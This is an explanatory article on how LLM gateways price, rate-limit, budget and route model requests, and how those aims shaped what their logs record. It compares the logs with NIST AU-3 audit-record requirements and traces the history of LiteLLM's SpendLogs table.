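# How spend metering and rate limiting shaped what LLM gateways log

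## What an LLM gateway does, and what its records can be for

An LLM gateway is a proxy server that passes requests from an organisation's applications to the companies that run large language models. These providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, which is usually a short word or part of a longer one. The gateway can check who is sending a request, add the right credentials, refuse the request if it would break a budget, choose which model receives it and record it in a log. Some vendors use the name "AI gateway", which usually means the same product, according to *What is an AI gateway?*, a guide from Langfuse, which sells both a gateway and a tool for tracing applications.

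Companies now use AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and software carries it out, for instance by refunding an order or changing a file. When an agent refunds the wrong customer, somebody will want to know what it did, for whom and with what effect. If every request to the model went through the gateway, the gateway's log is a natural place to look. But the log was designed mainly for other purposes, and what it contains depends a good deal on what the gateway's builders wanted it for.

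### Keys, bills and limits

Without a gateway, each application connects directly to each provider using a provider key, a secret string that identifies a paying account. According to MLflow, an open-source machine learning toolkit started by the data company Databricks, this leaves keys scattered across notebooks and machines, requires a different software library for every provider, and means nobody can say how many tokens a team used or what they cost. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites similar problems with integration, keys and billing as the reason companies use gateways.

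Providers and cloud platforms also cap how many tokens a customer may use per minute, and several applications may share one quota. An application may therefore get an error because another application used up the quota. Telkom University's *Introducing GenAI Gateway Capabilities in Azure API Management*, a repost of Microsoft's introduction to its own gateway features, includes the question of how to stop one application from using the whole quota and leaving none for the others.

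A project can use up its money in the same way. When MLflow's developers argued in August 2023 for putting limits into their gateway, they gave the example of a function that calls a model once for every row of a table. Someone who is neither malicious nor unusually careless runs it by accident on a huge table, and the project's budget is gone before anyone looks at a bill.

### One request, from application to provider and back

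MLflow's early gateway documentation includes a sample request that asks a chat model for the best day of the week. A typical gateway handles such a request as follows.

1. The application sends the question to the gateway's address instead of the provider's.
2. A credential goes with it. In many gateways this is a virtual key, which the gateway itself issued and which stands in for the provider's own key. An administrator can attach a budget, a rate limit or an expiry date to it. The gateway looks the key up and rejects the request if the account behind it has used up its allowance.
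3. The gateway chooses a destination. MLflow's term for this was a route: an entry in a configuration file that ties a name such as "chat" to a provider, a model and the provider's key.
4. The gateway puts the provider's key on the request, rewrites the request in that provider's format if it has to, and forwards it.
5. The provider runs the model and sends back the answer with a few numbers. In MLflow's sample these are 13 input tokens, 15 output tokens and 28 in total, next to the exact version of the model that answered.
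6. The gateway hands the answer to the application. It now has what it needs to work out a price, add that price to a running total for the key, and write a usage record: one log entry per request, with the token counts, the price, the timing and the account charged.

Unlike that exchange, an agent's request can lead to an action in the outside world. The model may return a tool call instead of a sentence. A tool call is a structured request that software run a named function with given arguments, such as issuing a refund for a certain amount on a certain order. The gateway forwards the tool call like any other reply. The application then runs the function, usually over a direct connection to the payment system that bypasses the gateway.

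The result of the refund reaches the gateway only if the application reports it back to the model in a later request. Applications commonly do this because most models keep no memory between requests and, as Lin and colleagues point out, each request has to include the whole conversation. So a gateway that stores the full text of requests and answers may well hold both the tool call and the application's account of its result, while one that stores only the numbers from step 6 holds neither.

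### What the first gateways were for

Databricks announced the MLflow gateway on 28 June 2023. Its press release, which survives as AAP's *Databricks Introduces New Generative AI Tools, Investing in Lakehouse AI*, lists central management of credentials first, then access-controlled routes, then the ability to swap one model for another. It gives cost as a reason for swapping models and mentions it again among planned features, saying the gateway "will also enable" caching of repeated prompts, and rate limiting "to manage costs". The release note for version 2.5.0, which introduced the gateway to MLflow users, mentions a standard interface and secure central credentials but not spending.

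Spending became the main concern within two months. The proposal of 25 August 2023 opens with the need for quotas, under the heading "Important now". MLflow's developers wanted administrators to be able to cap the number of requests per minute on each route, and their example allows 200 requests a minute, which they priced at about two dollars. They chose to limit requests rather than tokens partly because many self-hosted open-source models did not report token counts, whereas a gateway can always count requests. They deferred limits for individual users, and left usage tracking and reporting, which would have required a lasting record, to a separate document. A per-minute cap needs only a counter that resets every minute, so the developers could design it without first deciding what to log.

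Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, focused on visibility when it launched its gateway in beta on 27 September 2023. In *Announcing AI Gateway*, it promised to make applications "more observable, reliable, and scalable" by showing developers the number of requests, the number of users, the cost of running the application and the duration of requests. Cloudflare (2023) listed the same four measures in its press release and presented caching and rate limiting as ways to manage cost. These measures are totals, so they could show a developer how many people used an application but not who they were. At that stage, the application still used its own provider key, and the gateway logged each request and forwarded it with that key attached.

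The same announcement includes a plan for future records about people, the closest any of these launches came to the question of who did what. Cloudflare wanted organisations to be able to route all their employees' traffic to model providers through the gateway, log the users' requests, apply access policies and raise an alert on suspicious requests. Its example was an employee who pastes a secret key into ChatGPT by mistake. In mid-2024, InfoQ (2024) quoted three Cloudflare product managers, who said customers were still asking for more observability, control and tooling, which the providers had neglected while they focused on their models.

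Kong and Microsoft both started from an existing API gateway, the general-purpose kind that has long handled authentication and traffic limits for ordinary web services. Kong released six AI plugins on 15 February 2024. The first benefit it named was a single interface to many models, the second central storage of credentials, and the third a set of metrics: request and response tokens, and which providers and models people used, all of which a customer could send on to its usual monitoring tools. Kong also promised "visibility, control, and compliance" on every AI request, so it would be wrong to call this a pure spending product. But the compliance features worked on what went into the model. Administrators could require approved prompt templates, add standing instructions on forbidden topics, or block prompts that matched a rule. By the end of May, when the product became generally available,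 the order had changed, and the summary line in TDWI's *Kong AI Gateway Adds Enterprise Capabilities* (2024) begins with easier management of AI costs. (This is Kong's own press release in shortened form, and TDWI's editors decline to vouch for its claims.)

Microsoft's version was the most plainly about metering. Microsoft's *GA Azure OpenAI Token Limit Policy in Azure API Management* (2024), dated 21 May, announced the general availability of a rule that caps tokens per minute. The administrator can apply the cap by subscription key, by IP address or, according to Microsoft's documentation, by any expression the administrator writes. The documentation gives the example of 500 tokens a minute per subscription. A companion rule, which Microsoft's *Azure updates* scheduled for the same quarter, sends token counts to a monitoring service so that a company can compare use across applications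 and teams. Microsoft later recommended using those counts for chargeback (billing each department for its share), monitoring and capacity planning. In November 2024, *GPT-4o Support and New Token Management Feature in Azure API Management* (akamenev, 2024) introduced a token quota as another way to control consumption.

The focus on spending has continued beyond the early market. Mozilla.ai, a company that the Mozilla Foundation set up to work on open-source AI, announced its more recent gateway under the title *Control LLM Spend and Access with any-llm-gateway*. Its feature list starts with budgets that reset automatically each day, week or month, followed by virtual keys, each tied to a user for "spend tracking". The gateway logs every request with its token counts, cost and some metadata, for cost attribution and chargebacks. Administrators enter the price per token themselves, so the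 logged cost is the gateway's own calculation and can differ from the provider's invoice.

The launch statements do not fully support the claim that gateways began as meters. All of them mention spending, but MLflow and Kong led with keys and a common interface, and Cloudflare with visibility. Among other gateways, the open-source LiteLLM built its request log on top of spend totals, while a few began as tools for logging prompts. Launch posts are also advertising, and a product may store more than its announcement mentions. But they show fairly well which buyers the vendors had in mind, namely platform teams that share out a limited supply and finance teams that want to know where the money went. Both need only a count of usage and the account it belongs to. None of these announcements offered a record of what an application did with the model's answer.

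### Usage records, traces and accountability records

Suppose a customer-service agent refunds 400 euros on the wrong order. Three people at the company each open a different record, and a record that meets one person's needs could be useless to the other two.

The finance manager needs the usage record to see that the support team's key made two requests that afternoon, how many tokens they used and what they cost. She doesn't need the details of the refund for this. The usage record can be wrong, however, and she may have trouble finding out if the gateway belongs to a reseller. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways from the outside, all third-party services that sell access to other companies' models. They found charges that differed from the published prices and models that the gateway had replaced with others without telling the customer. A firm that runs its own gateway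 can at least inspect the configuration.

The engineer is trying to find out why the agent picked the wrong order. She wants a trace, which is a connected record of the steps the application took on one task: the documents it retrieved, its model requests and tool calls, how long each step lasted, and which steps fed which. Langfuse places the boundary between a trace and a gateway log at the request. The log can show what the application sent and what it cost, but the reason for sending it lies in the earlier steps, which the application has to record itself. Langfuse's business is tracing, so it has an interest in this distinction, but the limit follows from where the gateway sits. It applies to Langfuse's own gateway too, where teams that want a complex agent's tool calls have to add them from the application.

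An auditor, or the customer's lawyer, wants an accountability record, an entry from which a third party can tell who acted, on whose authority, with what arguments and with what outcome. Making the entry clear to a third party is the hardest requirement to meet, because an outsider reading it eight months later has nothing else to go on. An engineer can fill gaps in a trace from her knowledge of the code, and she can rerun the task. For the outsider, the entry itself must show that this agent, working for this employee, asked for a refund of this amount on this order, and that the payment system paid it.

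One log can serve more than one of these readers, and vendors have started to sell it that way. Langfuse attributes each request through its gateway to a key and the key's owner, stores the text of the request and answer if the customer switches on the full mode, and lists both cost management and an audit trail among the uses. Databricks' *June 2025 platform release notes* (2025) separated usage tracking, which was for cost, from payload logging, which stored the content of requests and responses for monitoring and audit. A customer could therefore have complete usage records but no stored content for an auditor to read.

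### A yardstick for the accountability record

Security specialists settled long ago what an audit record should contain. They did so without language models in mind, which makes their list a useful outside test of gateway logs. The list is control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), or SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST last issued a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, one institution's copy of the rule, places it in the low baseline, the set of controls that NIST expects even of systems where a breach would do limited harm.

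AU-3 has six items. The middle column below lists the kinds of content that NIST's guidance suggests for each, as Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces it. The right-hand column applies each item to the mistaken refund.

| AU-3 item | Content that the guidance suggests | For the agent's refund |
|---|---|---|
| a. What type of event occurred | Event descriptions, files involved | A refund |
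| b. When it occurred | Time stamps | The time at which the payment system made the refund |
| c. Where it occurred | Source and destination addresses, files involved | The payment system, and the account within it |
| d. Source of the event | User or process identifiers | The agent process that issued the call |
| e. Outcome of the event | Signs of success or failure, files involved | Whether the 400 euros left the account |
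| f. Identity of the individuals, subjects or objects associated with it | User or process identifiers, files involved | The agent, the employee it worked for, the customer, the order |

AU-3 leaves open which event a record is about, and whether a usage record meets its requirements depends on that choice. If the event is the model request, an ordinary usage record can reasonably be said to contain all six required items: a type (a chat request), a time, a destination (the provider and model), a source (the virtual key), an outcome (the request succeeded) and an identity (the account that pays). But the same record contains almost no information about the refund, since its time is the time of the conversation and its "success" means that the model replied. A vendor's claim that its gateway log is an audit trail can be ambiguous in the same way.

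Even for the right event, AU-3 sets only a minimum. Item f requires the identities of everyone associated with an event but not the relation between them, so a record could name both the agent and the employee without showing whether she had authorised the refund. The list also omits the arguments of the call, unless they count as part of the event's description. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has a separate control, AU-10, for non-repudiation, which means evidence strong enough that a person cannot later deny having acted. But NIST's guidance on AU-3 cautions that a trail that records inputs can expose personal information about the people who typed them.

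Under a related legal duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The amending law described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) has moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

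## How a gateway prices, limits and routes a request

PayPal's gateway is a useful example because its engineers have published its formulas as well as its features. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cosmos LLM Gateway, through which the company's developers and applications reach more than 100 models. In September 2026 it handled millions of requests and roughly 200 billion tokens a day, for more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses. Even at one dollar per million tokens, that would cost $200,000 a day. These usage figures are PayPal's own, but the documentation of other gateways describes much the same mechanisms.

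Cosmos divides the usual steps between two programs. A control service makes the decisions before the call, including whether the caller may use the model and whether the applicable budgets have room. A filter inside the proxy translates between the application's format and the provider's, and reads the token counts from the answer, which usually arrives as a stream of small pieces. When the stream ends, the filter sends the counts to the control service, which calculates the price and adds it to the caller's total.

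The gateway checks the budget before the call and deducts the cost afterwards. Most of the difficulty with budgets comes from the delay between the two, which can last seconds or minutes.

### Pricing

A gateway can price a request only after the answer is complete, because the price depends on the answer's length. The provider reports the token counts with the answer or at the end of a stream, and the gateway then looks up a price for each kind of token.

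There are more kinds than input and output. Providers can keep the processed form of a prompt's opening in a cache, and charge less when the next request begins the same way. Agents benefit most, because so much of each request repeats the one before. At PayPal, up to 96% of such lookups found a cached copy in the best workloads. Cosmos therefore stores five prices for each deployment, meaning a model as served by one provider in one place: input, output, cache reads, cache writes, and cache writes that last longer than usual. With *n* for the number of tokens of each kind and *p* for the price of that kind, the cost of a request is

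cost = (n_input × p_input) + (n_output × p_output) + (n_read × p_read) + (n_write × p_write) + (n_longwrite × p_longwrite)

Prices are in dollars per million tokens, so at $4 per million, each token costs 4 millionths of a dollar. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a request with 12,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens costs 12,000 × 4 = 48,000 millionths of a dollar for input and 800 × 20 = 16,000 for output, a total of $0.064. If 10,000 of the input tokens came from the cache, at $0.40 per million, the same request would cost 8,000 + 4,000 + 16,000 = 28,000 millionths, or $0.028. The total is 12,800 tokens in both cases, so the cost can't be calculated from a log that records only that total.

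Some models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. Cosmos can store a second set of prices, called a long-context tier, and applies it when ordinary input, cache reads and cache writes together exceed a threshold. The higher prices apply to the whole request, so the cost jumps at the threshold. If the threshold were 200,000 tokens and the input price doubled from $4 to $8 per million tokens, a prompt of 199,000 uncached tokens would cost about $0.80 and one of 201,000 about $1.61.

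The arithmetic is easy, and errors tend to come from its inputs. A gateway may, for example, have no price for a new model. The guide *Per-key dollar or token budgets*, for the open-source proxy agentgateway, warns that a dollar budget then charges nothing, reports no error and never rejects a request. According to Pangolin's *Budgets*, the Pangolin gateway similarly gives a request no dollar amount if the model is missing from its catalogue. The open-source LiteLLM makes a missing rate more visible. According to its *Spend Tracking*, it still logs the request at a price of zero, but it also prints a warning that names the missing rate and increments a counter on which an administrator can set an alarm.

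Two gateways can also price the same token counts differently. Pangolin charges cache writes at the ordinary input rate, whereas Cosmos has separate rates for them. Every gateway depends on the provider to report token counts honestly and completely. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists this among the assumptions behind any such accounting, and notes that a stream the application cancels may end before the usage figures arrive.

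Once the gateway has the counts, it no longer needs the text to price the request. A gateway can also read text without storing it. In Cosmos, the control service holds the complete request in memory because it contains the model's name, and a separate metrics service receives copies of requests and answers as they pass. PayPal's engineers report that in production the metrics service derives its numbers from those copies and does not store the content. For pricing, an agent's tool call is part of the output. A call that refunds 400 euros therefore costs about as much as one that refunds 40, and the amount refunded can't be determined from the price.

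To price a request, the gateway needs the model and deployment that handled it, the number of tokens of each kind it used, and the time it finished. Cosmos adds each request to its totals at the price in force when the request finished, so later price changes do not alter past spending.

### Rate limits

Gateways usually offer three limits: requests per minute, tokens per minute, and a budget for spending over a longer period, typically a day or a month. Some, including LiteLLM, can also cap how many requests a key has in progress at once.

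The per-minute limits use a few standard methods, which *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) describes along with how much memory each uses. In the simplest, a fixed window, the gateway counts requests from the start of each minute, refuses any beyond the limit, and resets the count when the next minute begins. Its weakness is that an application with a limit of 200 requests a minute can send 200 in the last second of one minute and 200 more in the first second of the next.

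A token bucket avoids the sudden reset. The tokens here are permits, unrelated to the tokens that models read. Each user has a bucket that holds, for example, 200 permits and refills steadily at 200 a minute. Every request takes one permit. A user who has been idle can send 200 requests at once, but then has to wait 0.3 seconds for each further one. A rolling window is stricter still. The gateway stores the time of every recent request and counts those in the last 60 seconds.

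Guan estimates that a fixed window or a token bucket takes 16 bytes per user. The fixed window stores a count and its start time, and the token bucket stores the permits left and the time of the last refill. A rolling window takes 8 bytes for each request up to the limit, so a million users with a limit of 100 would need 800 megabytes instead of 16. The rolling window stores only request times, and the gateway deletes each one as soon as it is too old to count, so a limiter could run for years without keeping any record of what a user did an hour ago.

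Limits on tokens per minute are harder to enforce because the size of the answer isn't known until after the gateway has sent the request. Apache APISIX, another open-source product, counts the tokens that the provider reports and rejects later requests once the quota is used up, according to its product description, *Open-Source AI Gateway for LLMs and AI Agents*. LiteLLM instead reserves tokens before the call, as it also does with money.

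### Budgets as sums over counters

For its developers' budgets, Cosmos keeps one running total per person, per model and per period, where a period is a particular day, week or month. It does not keep a total for each budget. When a request arrives, the gateway adds up whichever totals a budget covers and divides the sum by the budget's threshold. Sasidharan and colleagues call the result utilization:

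utilization(e, u, t) = (1 / θ) × Σ c(u, m, ω), summed over every model m that budget e covers

Here *u* is the user, *t* the time of the request, θ the budget's threshold in dollars, and *c* the total that the user has spent on model *m* in the current period ω. Suppose a budget allows each developer $500 a month on one vendor's largest models. If a developer has spent $310 on one such model and $170 on another, her utilization is 480 / 500 = 0.96. In the usual PayPal set-up, she has already received a warning email at 90%, but her next request still goes through. The gateway refuses requests when utilization is 1.0 or above.

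The refusal applies only to models the budget covers, so she can continue with a cheaper one outside it. Administrators can also pause access for some hours instead of blocking it, or run a new budget in a trial mode that calculates utilization without stopping anyone.

Because the totals exist independently of the budgets, a budget created on the 20th of the month immediately counts everything spent since the 1st. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* warns of the same effect: if a team member has spent $500 without a budget and an administrator then gives her a $100 budget, her next request fails.

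These totals take up little space. With 12,000 developers, 100 models and three periods open at a time, Cosmos would need at most 3.6 million of them, however many requests came in. PayPal also writes a priced usage record for every request to charge departments and analyse use, but it uses the totals for budgets. The budgets cover only traffic that belongs to a person, meaning developers and users of internal platforms. PayPal governs business applications separately, through their registrations.

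Budget periods of the same length can start at different times. In Agentgateway, a 24-hour period under the "rolling" setting is actually a fixed window that starts at midnight UTC. LiteLLM's ordinary daily budgets also reset at midnight UTC, but its per-model budget periods start when the first successful request finishes. An administrator can combine periods, for example $10 a day and $100 a month on the same key, so that one day's spending cannot use up the monthly budget.

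### Why budgets overshoot

In an example from Agentgateway's guide, a key has a budget of $0.008 and each request costs about $0.003. After two requests the total is about $0.006, which is under the limit, so the gateway lets a third through. The third brings the total to $0.00903, and only the fourth request fails. Pangolin works the same way, blocking a call only if a budget has already reached its maximum.

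When requests arrive one at a time, spending can exceed the budget by at most the cost of one request. Simultaneous requests can exceed it by more. Suppose the gateway has recorded $9.95 of spending against a $10 budget, and 20 calls arrive together, each costing $0.064 as in the earlier example. The gateway checks each call against the same $9.95 total and admits all 20. When they finish, it adds 20 × $0.064 = $1.28, bringing the total to $11.23. A thousand simultaneous calls would have brought it to $73.95, because the check doesn't account for other calls in progress.

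Agents make this pattern common, since one agent can hand parts of a task to several others that all call the model at once. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that spent more than their owners intended, from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. One user reported a loss of about $2,150. He searched for such failures, so the collection can't show how often they happen, and it leaves out closed products. Among the 110 entries in his wider catalogue, retry loops were the largest group, with 27, and 11 involved budgets that several agents shared. (A second reader agreed only moderately with how he had sorted the entries by cause.)

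Khan then tested several remedies on a retry loop from the catalogue, with a cap of two cents and 30 runs for each tool. Five existing tools exceeded the cap in every run. Three of them limited the number of steps an agent could take, which controls spending poorly. In a related test on other models, their overshoot reached 1,395% of the cap. The other two, including LiteLLM's budgets, tracked spending in dollars but checked it only after each call returned. Khan's own library never exceeded the cap. He acknowledges that the 30 runs were nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent trials would.

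More usefully, Khan found that several agents sharing one budget through an unprotected Python counter overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock on the counter, so that no agent could check it while another was between checking and deducting, they overspent in none. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate did as well as his library. So the gateway needs to check the budget and deduct from it in one step, before the call goes out.

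### Reserving an estimate

LiteLLM's documentation now describes a reservation of this kind, on by default, so Khan's finding about LiteLLM may apply to an earlier version or a different configuration. The gateway estimates a request's maximum cost from its contents and the model's prices. It reserves that amount, or refuses the request if the amount exceeds the remaining budget. When the answer arrives, the gateway replaces the reservation with the actual cost.

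With $0.05 left in the budget, none of the 20 calls above would get through, since each needs at least $0.064. Suppose instead that the recorded total is $9.00, leaving $1.00, and that each call allows up to 4,000 output tokens but uses only 800. The gateway has to reserve $0.128 per call, $0.048 for the input and $0.08 for the output. It accepts seven calls and refuses the other 13, although 15 would have fitted at their actual cost. As each accepted call finishes, half its reservation returns to the budget, so an application that retries a refused call may then succeed.

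Reservation therefore avoids overspending but causes unnecessary refusals, and how many depends on the estimate. Khan's default method estimates the cost from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. It reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. Adjusting the estimate based on past calls lowered the median to about 2.1. Counting tokens with the provider's own tokenizer was nearly exact, but added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds on average to every call.

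If an application sets no maximum answer length, LiteLLM has to estimate the length to limit tokens per minute. It recommends that administrators set the estimate near the 95th percentile of the model's past output lengths. Underestimating is worse than overestimating because it lets through more simultaneous calls than the limit can accommodate.

The estimate misses some costs. Reasoning models produce hidden text before they answer, and according to Khan, providers bill for it even though the maximum output length doesn't limit it. A batch job reaches LiteLLM as a reference to a file of prompts, so the gateway can't price the work when the application submits it. A reservation can also keep blocking requests after the call is over if the gateway never clears it. LiteLLM lets administrators turn reservation off for such cases, with a warning that simultaneous requests may then exceed the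 budget.

*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under controlled permissions, sets rules for the unclear cases. If the system can show that a call never started, it releases the reservation. If it cannot tell what happened after sending the call, and has no better measurement, it charges the full amount. The design also separates budget from permission, which a log reader could easily confuse. A budget check limits how much permitted work may run, but "it does not authorize that work". A record that the support agent was within budget when it asked for a refund is therefore no evidence that anybody had allowed it to give one. If the accounting fails after the refund has gone out, that failure does not reverse the refund.

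A company can also overspend when it runs several copies of its gateway. LiteLLM's copies share their counters through Redis, an in-memory data store. If Redis becomes unreachable, each copy uses its own counters for per-minute limits, so three copies together admit three times the limit. If Redis restarts from an old snapshot, the recorded spending can be too low for a while. LiteLLM has settings that refuse requests when it cannot verify the figures, but they are off by default. Once a budget is in force, Cosmos rejects a request if it cannot evaluate the spending rules. It keeps serving traffic if its metrics service fails, because PayPal's engineers decided that a monitoring fault should never stop anyone's work.

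Better budgets require slightly more data than the simplest ones. The gateway needs the key or user, the model, the time, the running total of requests, tokens or dollars, and the limit. To reserve an estimate, it also needs the maximum output length and an identifier for the pending call, both of which it can discard when the call ends.

### Routing

Many models are available from more than one place, and a gateway can spread requests among those places. With weighted routing, an administrator who gives one deployment a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1 sends three quarters of the traffic to the first. Apache APISIX offers weighted routing and consistent hashing, which sends requests that share a key to the same destination. In Cosmos, each deployment has a region and a priority.

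Sending a user's requests to the same place can save money because the cached prompt is there. For providers that support it, Cosmos can attach a scrambled code derived from the caller's identity, and from the session if the application supplies one, so that repeated turns reach the cached prompt. APISIX can choose a destination by comparing the prompt with stored examples. Few other routing methods use the text, and this one requires it only until the gateway has chosen a destination.

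The rest of routing is mostly a response to problems such as rate limits and slow calls. *HiveMind* (2026) presents a design for a proxy that schedules many agents at once. The proxy reads the provider's count of remaining requests and pauses agents when few are left. Some providers don't send this count, so the proxy also tracks requests and tokens per minute itself. It gradually raises the number of simultaneous calls while latency, the time recent calls have taken, is below a target, and cuts the number sharply when latency climbs. This method comes from how computers share a congested network. These decisions require only recent timings and counts, not information about what the agents are doing.

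When a call fails, the gateway needs the error code to decide whether to retry. A provider that is briefly unavailable may recover, but a malformed request will fail every time. Cosmos automatically retries once, at another endpoint, and only after a connection failure or a message that the service is unavailable. It returns every other error to the application. More retries would add load just when a provider is struggling, and the application may well have its own retry loop.

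If a deployment keeps failing, a gateway can temporarily stop sending it requests, which is called a cooldown. To do this, the gateway must count each deployment's recent failures and record when to try it again. With fallback, the gateway sends the request to a different model.

Exceeding a limit can also trigger fallback. By default, when a key exceeds its per-minute limit for one model and the administrator has named an alternative, LiteLLM sends the request there, and the application receives a successful response. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes how spending caps work the same way. Once a key exceeds its cap on one model, later requests go to the next model on a list without any error. A budget can also apply to a provider. In an example from LiteLLM's *Budget Routing*, the first request succeeds but uses up the OpenAI budget, so the second fails.

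When LiteLLM substitutes one model for another, it can charge the request to a per-model budget that it never checked. It checks the budget for the model that the application requested but charges the budget for the model group that answered. LiteLLM's log can hold both names, with the original in a separate field alongside the number of fallbacks. After a budget fallback, however, the two main model fields contain the replacement's name. Someone investigating a refund can learn from those fields which model decided to issue it, but not that the application had requested a different one.

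To route a request, a gateway needs the model requested, the deployment that received each attempt, how long each attempt took, the error code if it failed, and the number of attempts so far.

### Which job needs which field

The table covers all three jobs. Its last column is perhaps the most important for anyone who wants to use the log later, because several of these fields are useful to the gateway for only a few seconds.

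| Field | Job that requires it | How long the job needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the request | Pricing, limits, routing | Until the period or cooldown ends |
| Virtual key or user | Limits; routing to a warm cache | Until the period ends |
| Model requested | Limits, routing | During the call |
| Model and deployment that answered | Pricing, limits, routing | Until the gateway has charged the call |
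| Count of each kind of token | Pricing, token limits | Until the gateway has added it to a total |
| Cost | Budgets; routing by provider budget | Until the period ends, as part of a total |
| Maximum output length | Reservation | During the call |
| Latency | Routing | For a few recent calls |
| Error code | Routing; settling a reservation | Until the cooldown ends |
| Number of attempts | Routing | During the call |
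| Text of the prompt and answer | None after the call | During the call |
| Function and arguments of a tool call | None | Not needed |
| Result in the outside system | None | Not needed |

Chargeback requires keeping the key and the cost for longer, at least until the finance department settles the month's accounts. Monthly totals could be enough even for chargeback, although individual records help when somebody disputes a bill.

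For the mistaken refund, a gateway can price, limit and route requests without three of the six AU-3 items: that the event was a refund (item a), that it took place in the payment system (item c), and whether the money left the account (item e). These tasks give only partial support for recording the other three, which are time, source and identity. The gateway needs a source, but a virtual key may stand for a whole application rather than the agent process that issued the call. It also needs an identity to charge, which could be the employee's if budgets are personal, but none of the calculations use the customer or the order.

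The record falls furthest short in describing outcomes. Under an older version of NIST's guidance, reproduced in Tenable's *Content of Audit Records*, an outcome can include results specific to the event, such as the state of the system afterwards, as well as success or failure. Routing requires only information about whether the provider returned an answer. Apache APISIX leaves tool selection, workflow state and the application's own authorisation decisions to the software around the gateway. An operator who wants any of these in the gateway's log has to add them, because pricing, limits and routing don't require them.

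## How LiteLLM's spend totals became a request log

LiteLLM, which the company BerriAI develops, kept running totals of spending before it kept a log of requests. The log is a database table named LiteLLM_SpendLogs. The project publishes its code, including the schema file, which defines every table and its columns, so a reader can follow the log from its first draft and check whether each version would have contained the mistaken 400-euro refund.

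### A total for each key

LiteLLM's developers began by adding a numeric column named "spend" to the table of virtual keys. They did this in the code change *(feat) proxy server*, before the request log existed. Each row already held a key, its expiry date, the models it could use and some settings. Spend started at zero unless the person creating the key chose another figure.

By January 2024 LiteLLM also kept a total for each user. After each priced request it overwrote the old total with the new one. An administrator could see that $12.40 had been spent on a key, but not how many requests that covered or when they happened.

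### Pull request 1498

In January 2024 the developers merged pull request 1498, titled "Add Spend tracking logs". LiteLLM already ran a function after each answer, or at the end of the stream if the answer was streamed, to calculate the cost. It passed the cost to another function, update_database, which updated the totals for the user and the key. The pull request made update_database also write a row to the new LiteLLM_SpendLogs table. Each row needed more than the cost, so the developers also began passing in the request, the answer, and the start and end times.

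Logging depended on pricing because a single error handler covered the whole procedure. If the cost calculation raised an error, LiteLLM printed a debugging message and neither updated the totals nor logged the request.

The new table had 14 columns. NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.12*, which copies the notes for a release a few days later, includes a row from a developer's test. The right-hand column below summarises that row.

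| Column | What LiteLLM stored there | In the test row |
|---|---|---|
| request_id | The answer's identifier, or a random one | An identifier starting "chatcmpl" |
| call_type | The kind of request | A chat request |
| api_key | A hash of the virtual key | Masked in the notes |
| spend | The price in dollars | 0.0000725 |
| startTime | When the request began | 18 January 2024, 18:07:54 |
| endTime | When the answer was complete | 18:07:55 |
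| model | The model | A Cohere model |
| user | The user name that the application sent | "litellm-is-awesome-user" |
| modelParameters | Optional settings for the request | Empty |
| messages | The text sent to the model | "what llm are you-444" |
| response | The complete answer | A reply that it was a chatbot trained by Cohere |
| usage | Token counts | 7 in, 31 out, 38 in total |
| metadata | Details of the connection, deployment and key | The request's headers, among other things |
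| cache_hit | Whether the answer came from a cache | Empty |

Despite its name, the table held the whole exchange. If the support agent had requested its refund through this version, the response column would have contained the tool call, including the function's name, the order and the amount of 400 euros. Once the application sent the result back to the model, the messages column of the next row would have contained that result. The optional settings in modelParameters would normally have included the list of tools the application offered.

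The test row also has two faults that would matter to an investigator. First, its times are marked as UTC, but the answer stored in the same row has a creation time exactly eight hours later. LiteLLM had probably saved the local time on a computer in California and labelled it as UTC. Second, LiteLLM hashed the virtual key, storing a scrambled form that nobody can turn back into the original, so that people who read the log couldn't use it, but the authorization header in the metadata column still contained a working form of the key in plain text.

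Although the code for the spend totals wrote the row, an earlier draft shows that its contents were close to those of a general-purpose log. In that draft, LiteLLM's *(v0 ) working*, from before the merge, the table already had columns for messages, the response and model parameters, but none for the virtual key. The developers had only just renamed the cost column from "call_cost" to "spend". They also wrote in a code comment that the function that builds the row should become the standard one for logging to S3 and DynamoDB, two Amazon storage services, and to Langfuse, the tracing tool.

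### About a week with the text

The developers shipped the table in release v1.18.4, on or soon after 18 January 2024, judging by the date on a screenshot in the release notes. NewReleases' *github BerriAI/litellm v1.18.4*, a copy of those notes, includes the key, the date and time, the model, the spend, the messages and the response in its list of what the table logs. The developers presented the text as part of the feature, so they logged it deliberately.

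The same release began tracking cost per user. If an application included a user name in its request, LiteLLM added the cost to that user's total and created a new user if it didn't recognise the name. Another change let administrators limit the tokens and requests per minute of each key. Budgets for individual keys followed in v1.18.10.

LiteLLM v1.18.12, released on or after 23 January, added budgets that reset. At the end of each budget period, the gateway set the key's total back to zero, so the total no longer showed what the key had spent in earlier periods, but the log did. The release also gave administrators the first dedicated endpoint for retrieving the log, /spend/logs, alongside /spend/keys, which listed keys in order of spending.

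LiteLLM then stopped storing the text of prompts and answers in the SpendLogs table. Release v1.19.0 contains pull request 1597, titled "[Fix] SpendLogs stop logging messages, response in SpendLogs". Safety's *Litellm*, a security company's copy of the release notes, includes a screenshot from 24 January 2024 in its entry for that release. LiteLLM had therefore stored the text for about a week.

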